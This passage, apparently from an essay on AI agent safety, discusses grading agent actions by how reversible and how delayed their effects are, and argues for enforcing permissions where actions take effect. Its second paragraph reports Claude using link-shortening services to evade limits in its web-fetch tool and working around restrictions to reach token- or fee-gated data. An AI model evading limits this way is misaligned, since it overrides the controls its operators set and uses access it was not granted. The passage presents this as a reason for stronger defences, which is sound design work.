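The most serious objection is that nobody can grade actions reliably. The disagreements over the registry support this, and delay is harder to grade than reversibility because a company's records contain few mistakes that take a year to appear. But a grade that is too high only wastes a minute of someone's time, while one that is too low can lead to data loss, so the gate should choose the higher grade when in doubt. Companies can also test a grade by carrying out the undo, including after a colleague has made a later edit. For delay, they can start with a long assumed wait and a low cap, and relax both only after a check has been shown to find deliberately planted mistakes sooner.

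An agent may also get around the gate. Anthropic reports that Claude used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. A gate that checks only tool names would miss much of this. The company can also enforce limits where actions take effect, for example by giving the agent's account no permission to delete data and blocking its connections to unapproved websites. These limits would still hold if the gate graded a call wrongly, as long as the agent cannot change them.
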